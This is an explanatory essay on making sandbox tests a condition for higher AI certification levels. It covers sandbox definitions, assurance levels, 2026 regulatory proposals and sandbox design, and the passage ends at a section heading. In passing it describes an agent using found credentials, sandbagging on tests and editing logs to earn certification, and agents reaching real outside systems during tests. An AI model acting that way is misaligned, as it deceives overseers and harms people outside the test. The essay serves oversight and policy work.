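# Sandbox testing as a condition for higher AI certification levels: how it would work and what it can reveal

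## Sandboxes, certification and what a level measures

Sandbox testing means running an AI system in a closed, monitored environment, where evaluators can observe its actions and those actions cannot harm anyone outside. Developers and outside testers already do this routinely. Several proposals would require a developer to test a system in a sandbox, and an independent body to examine the results, before the system could move up to a higher certification level.

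How much a sandbox testing requirement could achieve depends partly on what "sandbox" and "level" mean. "Sandbox" has a technical meaning and a legal one. "Level" can refer to how dangerous a system is, how good the evidence about it is, or how freely it may act. A test that determines one kind of level may be only a small factor in another.

### Technical and regulatory sandboxes

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where a sandbox limits what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may reach. A user can then open a suspicious attachment without exposing the rest of the machine. AI researchers now also use the word for driving simulators, supervised field trials and "digital twins", which are computer models linked to a physical machine by a flow of data. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) objects that reviewers can learn very little from the shared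 name about the evidence each of these produces. The paper instead defines an AI sandbox by its function, as a controlled environment for testing AI systems at bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and preserving evidence. Simulators and supervised real-world trials can both qualify, but a setting with no meaningful boundary or no usable record does not.

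A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs one for finance, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. Singh and colleagues compare the two kinds as part of a longer list of test settings, and the differences that matter for certification are these:

| | Technical sandbox | Regulatory sandbox |
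|---|---|---|
| What forms the boundary | Technical and physical barriers, plus controls on data and operation | Law, procedure and supervision |
| What comes out of it | Scenarios, software versions, activity logs, records of attacks and interventions | Approvals, test plans, reports, written guidance |
| What it cannot establish alone | Safety in conditions that nobody modelled, measured or contained | Technical soundness, safety in deployment, or compliance beyond what the law and the evidence cover |

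A firm can be in a regulatory sandbox and a technical one at the same time, if its regulator asks for contained technical tests as part of the supervised trial. It can also go through a regulatory sandbox without running any such tests. Singh and colleagues write that people repeatedly mistake participation in a regulatory sandbox for technical validation or certification.

Singapore's AI Assurance Sandbox fits neither definition well, despite its name. The AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, opened it on 7 July 2025, after a pilot that had paired 17 companies deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The scheme introduces a company to a tester, gives guidance on what to test and how, and offers limited funding. Testing takes up to three months and ends in a case study or report. It covers finished applications but not the general-purpose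 models underneath them. According to the Foundation's page, the scheme provides neither a software environment for running the tests nor regulatory approval from any authority. A company may well learn a lot about its product this way, but whether the product is tested in a technical sandbox depends on the tester.

### An invented agent and the terms for testing it

An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A developer sells a software agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file system or a web browser. The agent maintains a company's software. A certifier has approved it for work on a closed company network, where a staff member must sign off every action with real consequences. The developer now wants the next level, which would let the agent act on the open internet without anyone approving its steps. It would download code, log in to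 outside services and write to suppliers. The certifier requires a sandbox test first.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a system or developer meets stated requirements. Singh and colleagues also reserve the word for formal third-party attestation. A signed statement from an outside laboratory that an agent meets a published standard would count as certification, but a developer's own published test results would not, however good they were.

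The *system under test* is the exact model version together with its tools, instructions, permissions and safeguards. An agent with access to company files and an agent with a web browser are different systems under test, even if they use the same model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, point out that switching on one new tool or relaxing a filter's threshold can materially change how easily people misuse a system or how badly it fails. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole system after examining only a part or a test configuration.

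*Capability* is what a system can do when someone makes it try. An evaluator might measure it by ordering the agent to break into a practice server and giving it fifty attempts. *Propensity* is what the system tends to do without such an order. To test that, the evaluator might ask the agent to update a web page, withhold the password, and see whether it stops and reports the problem or looks for somebody else's password. A highly capable agent might never look for one, while a weak agent might try constantly and fail. The agent's record on the company network is a poor guide to its propensity, since staff were there to refuse the bad steps.

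A *safeguard* is a measure that stops or limits harmful use or action, such as a filter that blocks any outgoing message containing a password. The staff member's sign-off, which the developer is asking to remove, is also a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep a model low-risk even when its raw capabilities and propensities are worrying. An agent's good conduct under one set of controls may therefore be due more to the controls than to the agent.

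### The three things a level can grade

**Danger.** In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, proposed four tiers for AI systems, the first three based on a classification by the AI company Anthropic. A program that only plays chess is in the first tier. The second tier is for systems with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that gives bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful. The third is for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomous capability. The fourth is for systems that could lead to AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive work as well as a human expert.

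Developers don't want a higher tier on this scale because it brings heavier duties. In a sandbox test, evaluators try to bring out the worst the system can do, and their findings help to determine its tier. If they find little, the duties stay light, so the developer gains from a weak test. The Institute's scheme partly remedies this by also listing amounts of computation as triggers (10<sup>26</sup> operations for the third tier, 10<sup>27</sup> for the fourth), which no test result alters.

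The scheme also requires different kinds of evidence before deployment as the tiers rise, and sandbox testing would be most useful near the bottom of the scale. In the second tier, national authorities carry out safety audits that include red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, which a sandbox is well suited to. For the third tier, the developer must submit, and the authorities must approve, a numerical bound on the risk of major harm. Test runs can help estimate that bound but are unlikely to be enough to establish it. The fourth tier requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model meets its specification, which test runs cannot provide.

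**Confidence in the evidence.** The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how thorough an audit is. At higher levels, auditors spend more time, examine more of the company and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries through an outside interface and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
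| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the system's internals, company documents and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

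A high level reflects how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how good the company's safeguards are. As Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor. The upper levels are not yet available. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more.

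On this scale, a sandbox test is one piece of evidence, and its value depends on what else the auditor could check. If the certifier tests the invented agent for three weeks through an outside interface and takes the developer's word for which version it is testing, the result supports an AAL-1 statement at best. The same test runs could support more if the certifier also confirmed that customers will get the tested version and examined the model's internals for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Both checks belong to AAL-2. At the higher levels, an auditor also needs a good deal of information that no sandbox test can provide, such as how the company makes its release decisions.

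The term "AI Assurance Level" has at least two very different meanings. Brundage and colleagues had finished most of their paper when they learned of the earlier one.

Driverless vehicles are the clearest working example of testing as a condition for permission to act. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' current rules, summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests on public roads with a safety driver behind the wheel, then tests without a driver, and only then may apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

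The counterpart of the sandbox comes before all of these levels. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bars a manufacturer from testing on public roads until it has tested the vehicles in controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, every set of conditions in which it intends to drive them. The manufacturer must also have reasonably determined that the vehicles are safe to drive in those conditions. It therefore judges the simulated stage itself, although the department reviews a description of the safety case before issuing a permit and may consult outside experts. Simulated testing counts towards entry to the lowest level, while the later levels depend heavily on miles driven in real traffic, at first with a person ready to take over.

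No such system of levels is in force for software agents, but researchers have drafted several. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels, from least to most autonomous, are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and surroundings, so a highly capable agent can be at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. It also suggests that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers, and other agents, how a given agent behaves.

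*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a ladder that fits the invented case more closely. It runs from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it may hand part of its authority to other agents. At A2, a person or an equivalent outside check must approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. At A3, the agent acts alone within set limits. The developer is therefore applying to move from A2 to A3, but also to move the agent from a closed network to the open internet, which the ladder does not cover. A certifier could test the two changes separately, for instance by removing the approval requirement while the agent stays on the company network.

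How much harder should the test for a higher rung be? *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a simple rule. If autonomy level *j* is higher than level *i*, then

|S<sub>j</sub>| > |S<sub>i</sub>| and θ<sub>j</sub> > θ<sub>i</sub>,

where |S| is the number of test scenarios and θ is the score needed to pass. In other words, more freedom requires more tests and a higher mark. The paper presents this as a design requirement and offers no proof that it makes agents safer. It is sensible as far as it goes. However, the developer could satisfy the first half by adding a thousand more tasks of the kind the agent already does on the company network, and the certifier would learn next to nothing about the internet.

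A certifier has to rely most heavily on a sandbox result when the level sets what an agent is permitted to do. A diagnosis of danger is useful even if the test was artificial, because a system that broke into a practice server has shown that it can. A permission level is a prediction that an agent that behaved well while contained and watched will continue to do so when it is neither. The certifier in the invented case still needs the other two scales, since how much freedom to risk depends on the harm the agent could do and the quality of the evidence. But a customer who saw only "level 3" on a certificate would have to guess whether the agent was unusually dangerous, well examined or free to act alone.

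### What a clean record would mean

Suppose the agent completes its tasks in the sandbox without taking a forbidden action or setting off any monitor's alarm. What could the certifier justifiably claim on that basis?

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for the answer that separates a claim about the test from a claim about deployment. The first specifies what property the system had in this sandbox, across the scenarios the testers ran, along with the assumptions, the method of measurement and the uncertainty. The second follows only as far as the assumptions justify it.

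For the invented agent, the first claim might be "This version, with these tools and this filter, took no unauthorised action in the scenarios we ran on an imitation of the internet." The second would be "This agent will take no unauthorised action when it works alone on the real internet." Complete activity logs can establish the first claim, but the developer's application depends on the second. To infer the second from the first, the certifier has to assume that the imitation matched the real internet in the respects that matter, that the scenarios included the situations in which the agent would go wrong, and that the monitors could have detected a violation.

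## How sandbox testing would be required before higher-level approval

Before the hypothetical agent is allowed onto the open internet, someone has to judge whether the certifier's assumptions about the sandbox hold. An approval procedure specifies who makes that judgement, what evidence they need, and when the judgement expires. No authority yet runs a complete procedure of this kind for software agents, but four American proposals from the summer of 2026 contain most of the parts.

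In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed testing duties for large developers and several ways for a government agency to block a dangerous model. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same month as Anthropic, and Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal that would have government examiners do the testing.

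All four concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and the handful of companies that train the largest models. Their rules would not apply to a maker of office software, so this example assumes that the developer of the invented agent is one of those companies.

### The application and the frozen version

Under Hassabis's plan, a review would start when a model becomes "frontier-class" by passing set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. OpenAI would also set thresholds for deciding when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. Triggers based on capability alone could miss the hypothetical agent. It would use the same model on the internet as on the company network, so moving it to the internet would greatly increase its freedom without changing its scores.

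Anthropic's trigger fits better. A developer would have to publish new test documentation when releasing either a markedly more capable model or one with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Removing the staff member's sign-off arguably counts as weakening safeguards, if the sign-off guards against one of the risks the framework lists. A certifier whose levels are based on what a model is permitted to do can avoid that question by treating any request for more permission as a trigger.

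The developer then submits one fixed version of the system for testing. The certifier records a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer repairs a fault partway through testing, the earlier and later results come from different versions of the system, so the certifier should restart the affected tests.

A fingerprint helps less when the model runs on the developer's servers and testers reach it through an outside interface, because they have to trust the developer about which version they are testing. At the second of their four assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to check that customers are getting the model the auditors examined.

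Testers also need more access than a customer has. Brundage and colleagues expect them, even at the lowest assurance level, to have access to several versions of the model and its written reasoning, and to be able to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. With the password filter off, the certifier can tell whether the invented agent avoids sending passwords to strangers or tries to send them and is blocked by the filter. Thieves may also want a version without safeguards, so Anthropic would require outside testers to have security proportionate to the damage that misuse could do.

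Some developers already give outside evaluators deep access by contract. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can see unfinished model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI signed these agreements voluntarily, though under political pressure. A certifier for higher levels would need a right to the same material.

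The tester would also need to be independent of the applicant. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", where companies seek the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. ARI proposes passing all fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of a tester's revenue from any one developer.

### The test plan and the pass mark

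The developer should know what the certifier is testing for but not the exact tests. A public part of the plan can state the property ("the agent does not use credentials that nobody gave it"), the kinds of situation in which the certifier will check it, and the pass mark. The scenarios stay secret. One might include a supplier's web page with an administrator's password in a hidden comment. A developer that knew about that page could train the agent to ignore that password without changing its general habit of using credentials it finds. This could also happen by accident, for instance if a copy of the page ended up in the training data.

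Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, rather than just check the ones the company prefers, and to protect both against gaming. But if the tests are kept secret, a developer that fails one can hardly contest the result. The certifier could show the developer the failed scenarios in confidence after the decision and retire them from future use, but it would then have to keep paying for new ones.

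In the first test runs, the agent should work exactly as it would for customers, with every safeguard on. Other runs can remove safeguards one at a time, or order the agent to attempt something harmful, to show how much depends on each safeguard. The certifier keeps complete logs. It also inspects the developer's practices, because tests of the model miss some failures. According to ARI, tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while inspections can uncover a company's failure to run its tests at all.

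The certifier should write down the pass criteria before the first run. For the invented agent they might be:

- no login to an outside account that the task did not authorise, in any run;
- the agent stops and reports the problem in at least 95% of scenarios where a credential is missing;
- it finishes at least 80% of ordinary maintenance tasks within its limits.

The last criterion is included because an agent that does nothing would pass every test of restraint. The percentages are invented, and how much a score proves depends on the number and choice of runs. The proposals include written thresholds of this kind. ARI would require each developer to state which model behaviour or test results would oblige it to respond.

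Setting the criteria early matters most when a launch date is near. After a bad result, the developer will have a strong incentive to blame the test environment, and sometimes the developer will be right, because simulated websites break. The plan should therefore also state what makes a run invalid and limit how often a developer may resubmit the agent, so that it doesn't pass by luck after repeated attempts.

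### Decision, appeal and conditions

The certifier can approve the application, refuse it or grant a narrower approval. For example, an agent that handles downloads well but misuses credentials could be allowed to work alone on public code sites but still need a sign-off before logging in anywhere. Before the decision becomes final, the developer gets a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues support this as a matter of fairness, provided the company cannot use it to influence the conclusions.

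The proposals differ most on who may block a release. OpenAI would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend protections, but CAISI could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

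Khan objects that this rule is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The objection seems right, especially for a certification level that grants permissions. Under OpenAI's default, the hypothetical agent could start acting alone on the internet because the certifier was short-staffed.

Under the options Anthropic offers lawmakers, an agency might fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies, or limit it to listed violations so that it could not act on its own opinion of the risk. One listed violation is a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe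 even with its safeguards on. Developers could challenge a remedy through a fast court review.

ARI is stricter about what happens during a dispute. If the parties disagree about whether a protection is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. This is fairly mild for an agent seeking promotion, because it can keep working at its present level. The invented agent would stay on the company network, and staff would approve its consequential actions while a panel that took no part in the tests heard the appeal.

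Approval should come with conditions. The certificate for the hypothetical agent could list the permitted tools, cap its spending, require live monitoring, and widen access in stages. It should also require the developer to report serious incidents by a deadline, and Anthropic proposes 15 days from discovery for the most serious ones. A certificate should not protect the developer in court. ARI states that no examination result creates immunity or even a presumption against liability, so the developer still has a reason to look for faults after passing.

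### When approval lapses

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically if any of them stops being true.

If the invented agent gets a new underlying model, the certifier should repeat the whole test. If it gets a new payment tool, the certifier should test that tool and the ways the agent could combine it with the old ones. If the developer loosens the password filter, the certifier should repeat the runs whose outcome depended on the filter. Even rewording the agent's instructions can change its behaviour, so a short standard set of tests would be sensible then too.

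Approval can also become outdated even if the agent stays the same. A month after the certifier finishes, criminals may invent a new way to hide commands in web pages. A fixed expiry date deals with this crudely but reliably.

After an incident, such as the agent logging in to a stranger's account, the certifier should return the agent to supervised work at once, find the cause, and add scenarios based on the event before any retest. ARI would let incident reports and whistleblowers trigger a special examination. If severe harm were imminent, senior officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

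If approval lapses too easily, a developer that updates its agent every week might never hold a valid certificate, or might postpone an urgent security fix to keep one. OpenAI's blueprint similarly calls for an evaluation process that does not discourage gradual releases.

### Two working precedents

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has an established procedure for handling updates. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the product's security claims and the conditions in which they should hold. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. After a minor change, the manufacturer can keep the certificate by submitting an analysis of the change's effect on security, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

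The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels. At the first, the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as its documents describe. By the fourth, it also examines the design and some of the source code, and the seventh requires formal, mathematical verification of the design. The levels grade the depth of the evidence, so a product with few security functions can earn a high level. A buyer who turns on a feature outside the certified configuration loses much of the benefit of certification. A certificate for the invented agent would have the same weakness if a customer connected the agent to an untested tool.

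Singapore's system for approving driverless vehicles is a closer model for permission to act. The Land Transport Authority requires a vehicle to pass a safety assessment on a closed circuit before it can be tried on public roads. The circuit imitates local streets, with junctions, traffic lights and equipment that produces rain. Road trials begin with a safety operator on board, and the vehicle faces further assessment before it gains more freedom.

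This is a nearly pure example of sandbox testing as a condition of a higher level. California also requires testing in controlled conditions first, but it lets the manufacturer judge that stage, while in Singapore the authority decides. A pass on Singapore's circuit leads only to a supervised trial. The invented agent's developer is asking for a much bigger step, straight from the sandbox to unsupervised work. Under Singapore's approach, the agent would first work on the real internet with a person ready to stop it.

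### What each AI Assurance Level can catch

Like the levels in Common Criteria, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence, but they apply to whole companies as well as products. Assessment at each level would catch faults missed at the level below.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. An AAL-1 auditor can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor would probably miss an ability that takes skilled elicitation to reveal, and can't detect intentional concealment. If the developer of the invented agent submitted a specially well-behaved version, the auditor would have little chance of noticing.

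At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues set as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves. They can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results by rerunning some of the company's tests and removing its safeguards. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled represent the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

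AAL-3 would remove most of the need to trust the company. It requires tools and institutions that were missing when Brundage and colleagues wrote, though they thought it might be possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors must account for the company's use of computing power from records that the company cannot secretly rewrite. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body must be able to inspect it.

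AAL-4 has to work even against a company that is trying hard to cheat. The hardware checks would include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and several teams with no shared dependencies would each verify the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that AAL-4 will be possible in late 2027 at the earliest, again only with heavy investment, and that either upper level would cost several million dollars a year.

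The shortage of auditors may delay testing as much as the shortage of tools. ARI finds no healthy market in independent verification, so it would start with government examiners. Khan says of OpenAI's plan that certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but that the United States has only about five frontier developers.

A certifier could reasonably require evidence at AAL-2 before allowing the invented agent to act unsupervised, if only to confirm that customers will get the version the certifier tested.

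### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | When | Voluntary or binding | What failure entails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Cyber, biological and deception or agentic risks | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, binding later | At first, possibly a coordinated slowdown; later, no release in the US market |
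| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Regularly, beginning within six months of the law | Binding | Fines, a bar on further releases or limits on existing models, depending on the law |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Before public release of the most capable models | Binding evaluation, non-binding advice | The developer may still release, but must publish the findings and its response |
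| ARI, August 2026 | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private firms | Five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | At critical points in development and use, including use inside the company | Binding | Penalties; a halt in serious cases |

Anthropic's plan is looser than aviation regulation, although people often compare the two. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, compares Anthropic's proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants mandatory testing. But an aircraft maker needs a certificate for each design before it carries passengers, while Anthropic asks for regular outside evaluation and lets lawmakers choose how strongly to enforce it. A new model could therefore reach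 the public between two evaluations.

Hassabis's plan would eventually impose the firmest requirement. Once the test protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the United States. Until then, compliance would be voluntary, which Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, says makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". The plan also leaves open how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

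Anthropic, OpenAI and ARI describe evaluations in some detail, but none of them makes a sealed environment a separate legal requirement. OpenAI comes closest by asking for CAISI to have access to classified computing environments. A tester would need some kind of sandbox to examine dangerous cyber skills safely, but these proposals would leave its quality to the tester.

Earlier proposals put more weight on permission. The Future of Life Institute's tiers require stronger evidence before deployment as the danger rises. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require the largest projects to get a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. The Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, called for simulations before licensing. The four 2026 proposals concentrate on release and use, and none would require a developer to get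 a licence before starting training.

### What is in force in December 2026

No law in force requires general-purpose AI models to pass a sandbox test before receiving a higher level of approval. None of the four 2026 proposals would either, because none has successive levels of permission. The later stage of Hassabis's proposal comes closest, with a single gate that every frontier model would have to pass.

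The European Union has the most developed sandbox rules, but they concern regulatory sandboxes. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a firm that leaves a regulatory sandbox receives an exit report on its activities, results and lessons. The firm may use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. Regulators and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also avoids administrative fines, though it stays liable for damage to others.

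An exit report is therefore useful evidence, but not a certificate. Joining a regulatory sandbox is voluntary, and firms that don't join can reach the market through the ordinary assessment. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't require a regulator's approval before release.

In the United States, Khan describes the approach of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued in June 2026, as voluntary preclearance. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

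The government has blocked models even without a required test. In June, according to TechCentral, the commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around a safeguard. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, arguing that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules or protocol. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a second improvised intervention that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

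ARI goes further, stating that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. If so, American developers already face a kind of approval, but without a published pass mark they cannot prepare for it, and the public can learn little from the result.

California's Senate Bill 53 takes a different approach, described in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Frontier companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the claims. New York and Illinois (Senate Bill 315) have followed with similar frameworks. ARI objects that the state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. The laws create a record that a certifier could use, but they don't establish certification levels to which a model could be promoted.

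Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not trying to impose requirements. Developers can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

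OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan a more formal scheme, run by a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that they would set up by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. The authority would set standards for testing before release and for certifying outside auditors, and is modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies had wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

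On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans to go further by requiring frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with significant penalties for refusing. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or starting date yet. Requiring companies to allow an evaluation is also weaker than requiring them to pass one.

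### The case against drug-style approval

Medicines are the usual model for approval before sale. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the US Food and Drug Administration's approach would suit frontier AI badly. They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. A required sandbox test would fit this definition if a government ran the scheme.

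One difficulty is defining the product to be approved. A drug's chemical composition stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a developer can retrain an AI model after testing, and customers can give it new tools or build it into products the developer didn't foresee. The obvious solution is to approve an exact configuration and let the approval lapse when the configuration changes, as Common Criteria does. This works reasonably well for the hypothetical agent, whose developer controls the servers. It fails for a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then alter the model and no authority can recall it.

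Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can count heart attacks in two groups of patients, but nobody can list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. Anthropic and ARI respond by naming a few areas of risk and allowing regulators to add more. That gives testers specific risks to test for, though Khan observes that two of the areas on OpenAI's similar list, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measurement. A permission level is easier to test because the certifier can list actions that the agent must not take and count them, even though it can't list everything that might go wrong on the internet.

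An unsafe medicine mainly injures the people who take it, but an AI system can injure people who never chose to use it, and a thief could copy a dangerous model before any regulator had seen it. Approval at the point of sale would therefore come too late. Salvador's gate before training and ARI's inclusion of models that companies use internally are two possible solutions, but both would make the regulator's job considerably bigger.

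Responsibility is also more divided than it is for a drug. One company may train the model behind an agent, another may write the tools, and the customer may supply the passwords. The certifier can make one certificate holder responsible for the whole configuration. It would still need conditions that bind the customer, since even a careful developer cannot stop a customer from giving the agent far more access than the certifier tested.

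Carpenter and Ezell leave approval open as an option, since they expect experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods to remove some of the difficulties. Khan worries about who will develop those methods. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop them with the companies whose models it evaluates, partly from measurements the companies supply. Some of this is unavoidable because those companies have much of the expertise. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body.

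## How a test environment is built and kept contained

The 2026 proposals leave the design of the test environment mostly to the testers. That design determines what a certifier can learn about an agent and whom the agent could harm if it misbehaves. It is also easy to get wrong, even for organisations with specialist staff. In the summer of 2026, agents reached real outside systems in harmful ways during tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

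### The eight components of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox, *S*, as a combination of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In the test of the invented agent, they could be as follows:

| Component | Meaning | In the invented agent's test |
|---|---|---|
| U: system under test | The exact version, with its tools and safeguards | The agent, its model, browser, instructions and password filter |
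| E: environment | The world around the system | Imitation code sites and supplier websites, an email service, a payment service with play money |
| B: boundary | The barriers between the test and everything else | Separate machines with no route to the real internet; accounts that work nowhere else |
| C: controllable inputs | Whatever the testers can vary | Tasks, missing credentials, hostile web pages, broken services |
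| M: monitors | The means of measuring what happens | Logs of every command, message and login; an alarm on outgoing traffic |
| I: interventions | Ways to restrict or stop a run | Time and spending limits; an off switch outside the sandbox |
| A: evidence | The records that remain afterwards | Scenario files, software versions, logs, scores and approvals |
| R: residual risk | What the controls do not cover | An unknown flaw in the isolation software; situations that nobody thought to imitate |

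Safeguards are easy to put in the wrong row. The agent's password filter is part of the system under test because customers will get it too. If the certifier adds its own block on outgoing messages, that block is part of the boundary, and customers won't have it. If the agent tries to send a password to a stranger and only the certifier's block stops the message, the agent has failed, even though nobody was harmed. Giving the agent credit for the block would mean approving a product that doesn't include it.

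The off switch and the logs also have to work independently of the agent. Singh and colleagues give an example from robotics, where a software stop offers no independent protection if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. The equivalent mistake with a software agent would be to keep the off switch, or the only copy of the logs, on a machine the agent can reach.

A sandbox can fail by letting harm out, which Singh and colleagues call a containment breach. It can also fail through "evidentiary corruption", in which a change to the environment, inputs, monitors or records creates false assurance:

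(E, C, M, A) → (E′, C′, M′, A′)

The primes mark the altered versions. A developer might leave out the bad runs, for instance, or an agent might edit a log. This corruption need not hurt anyone during the test, but it could earn the agent a certificate it doesn't deserve.

### One run, from setup to teardown

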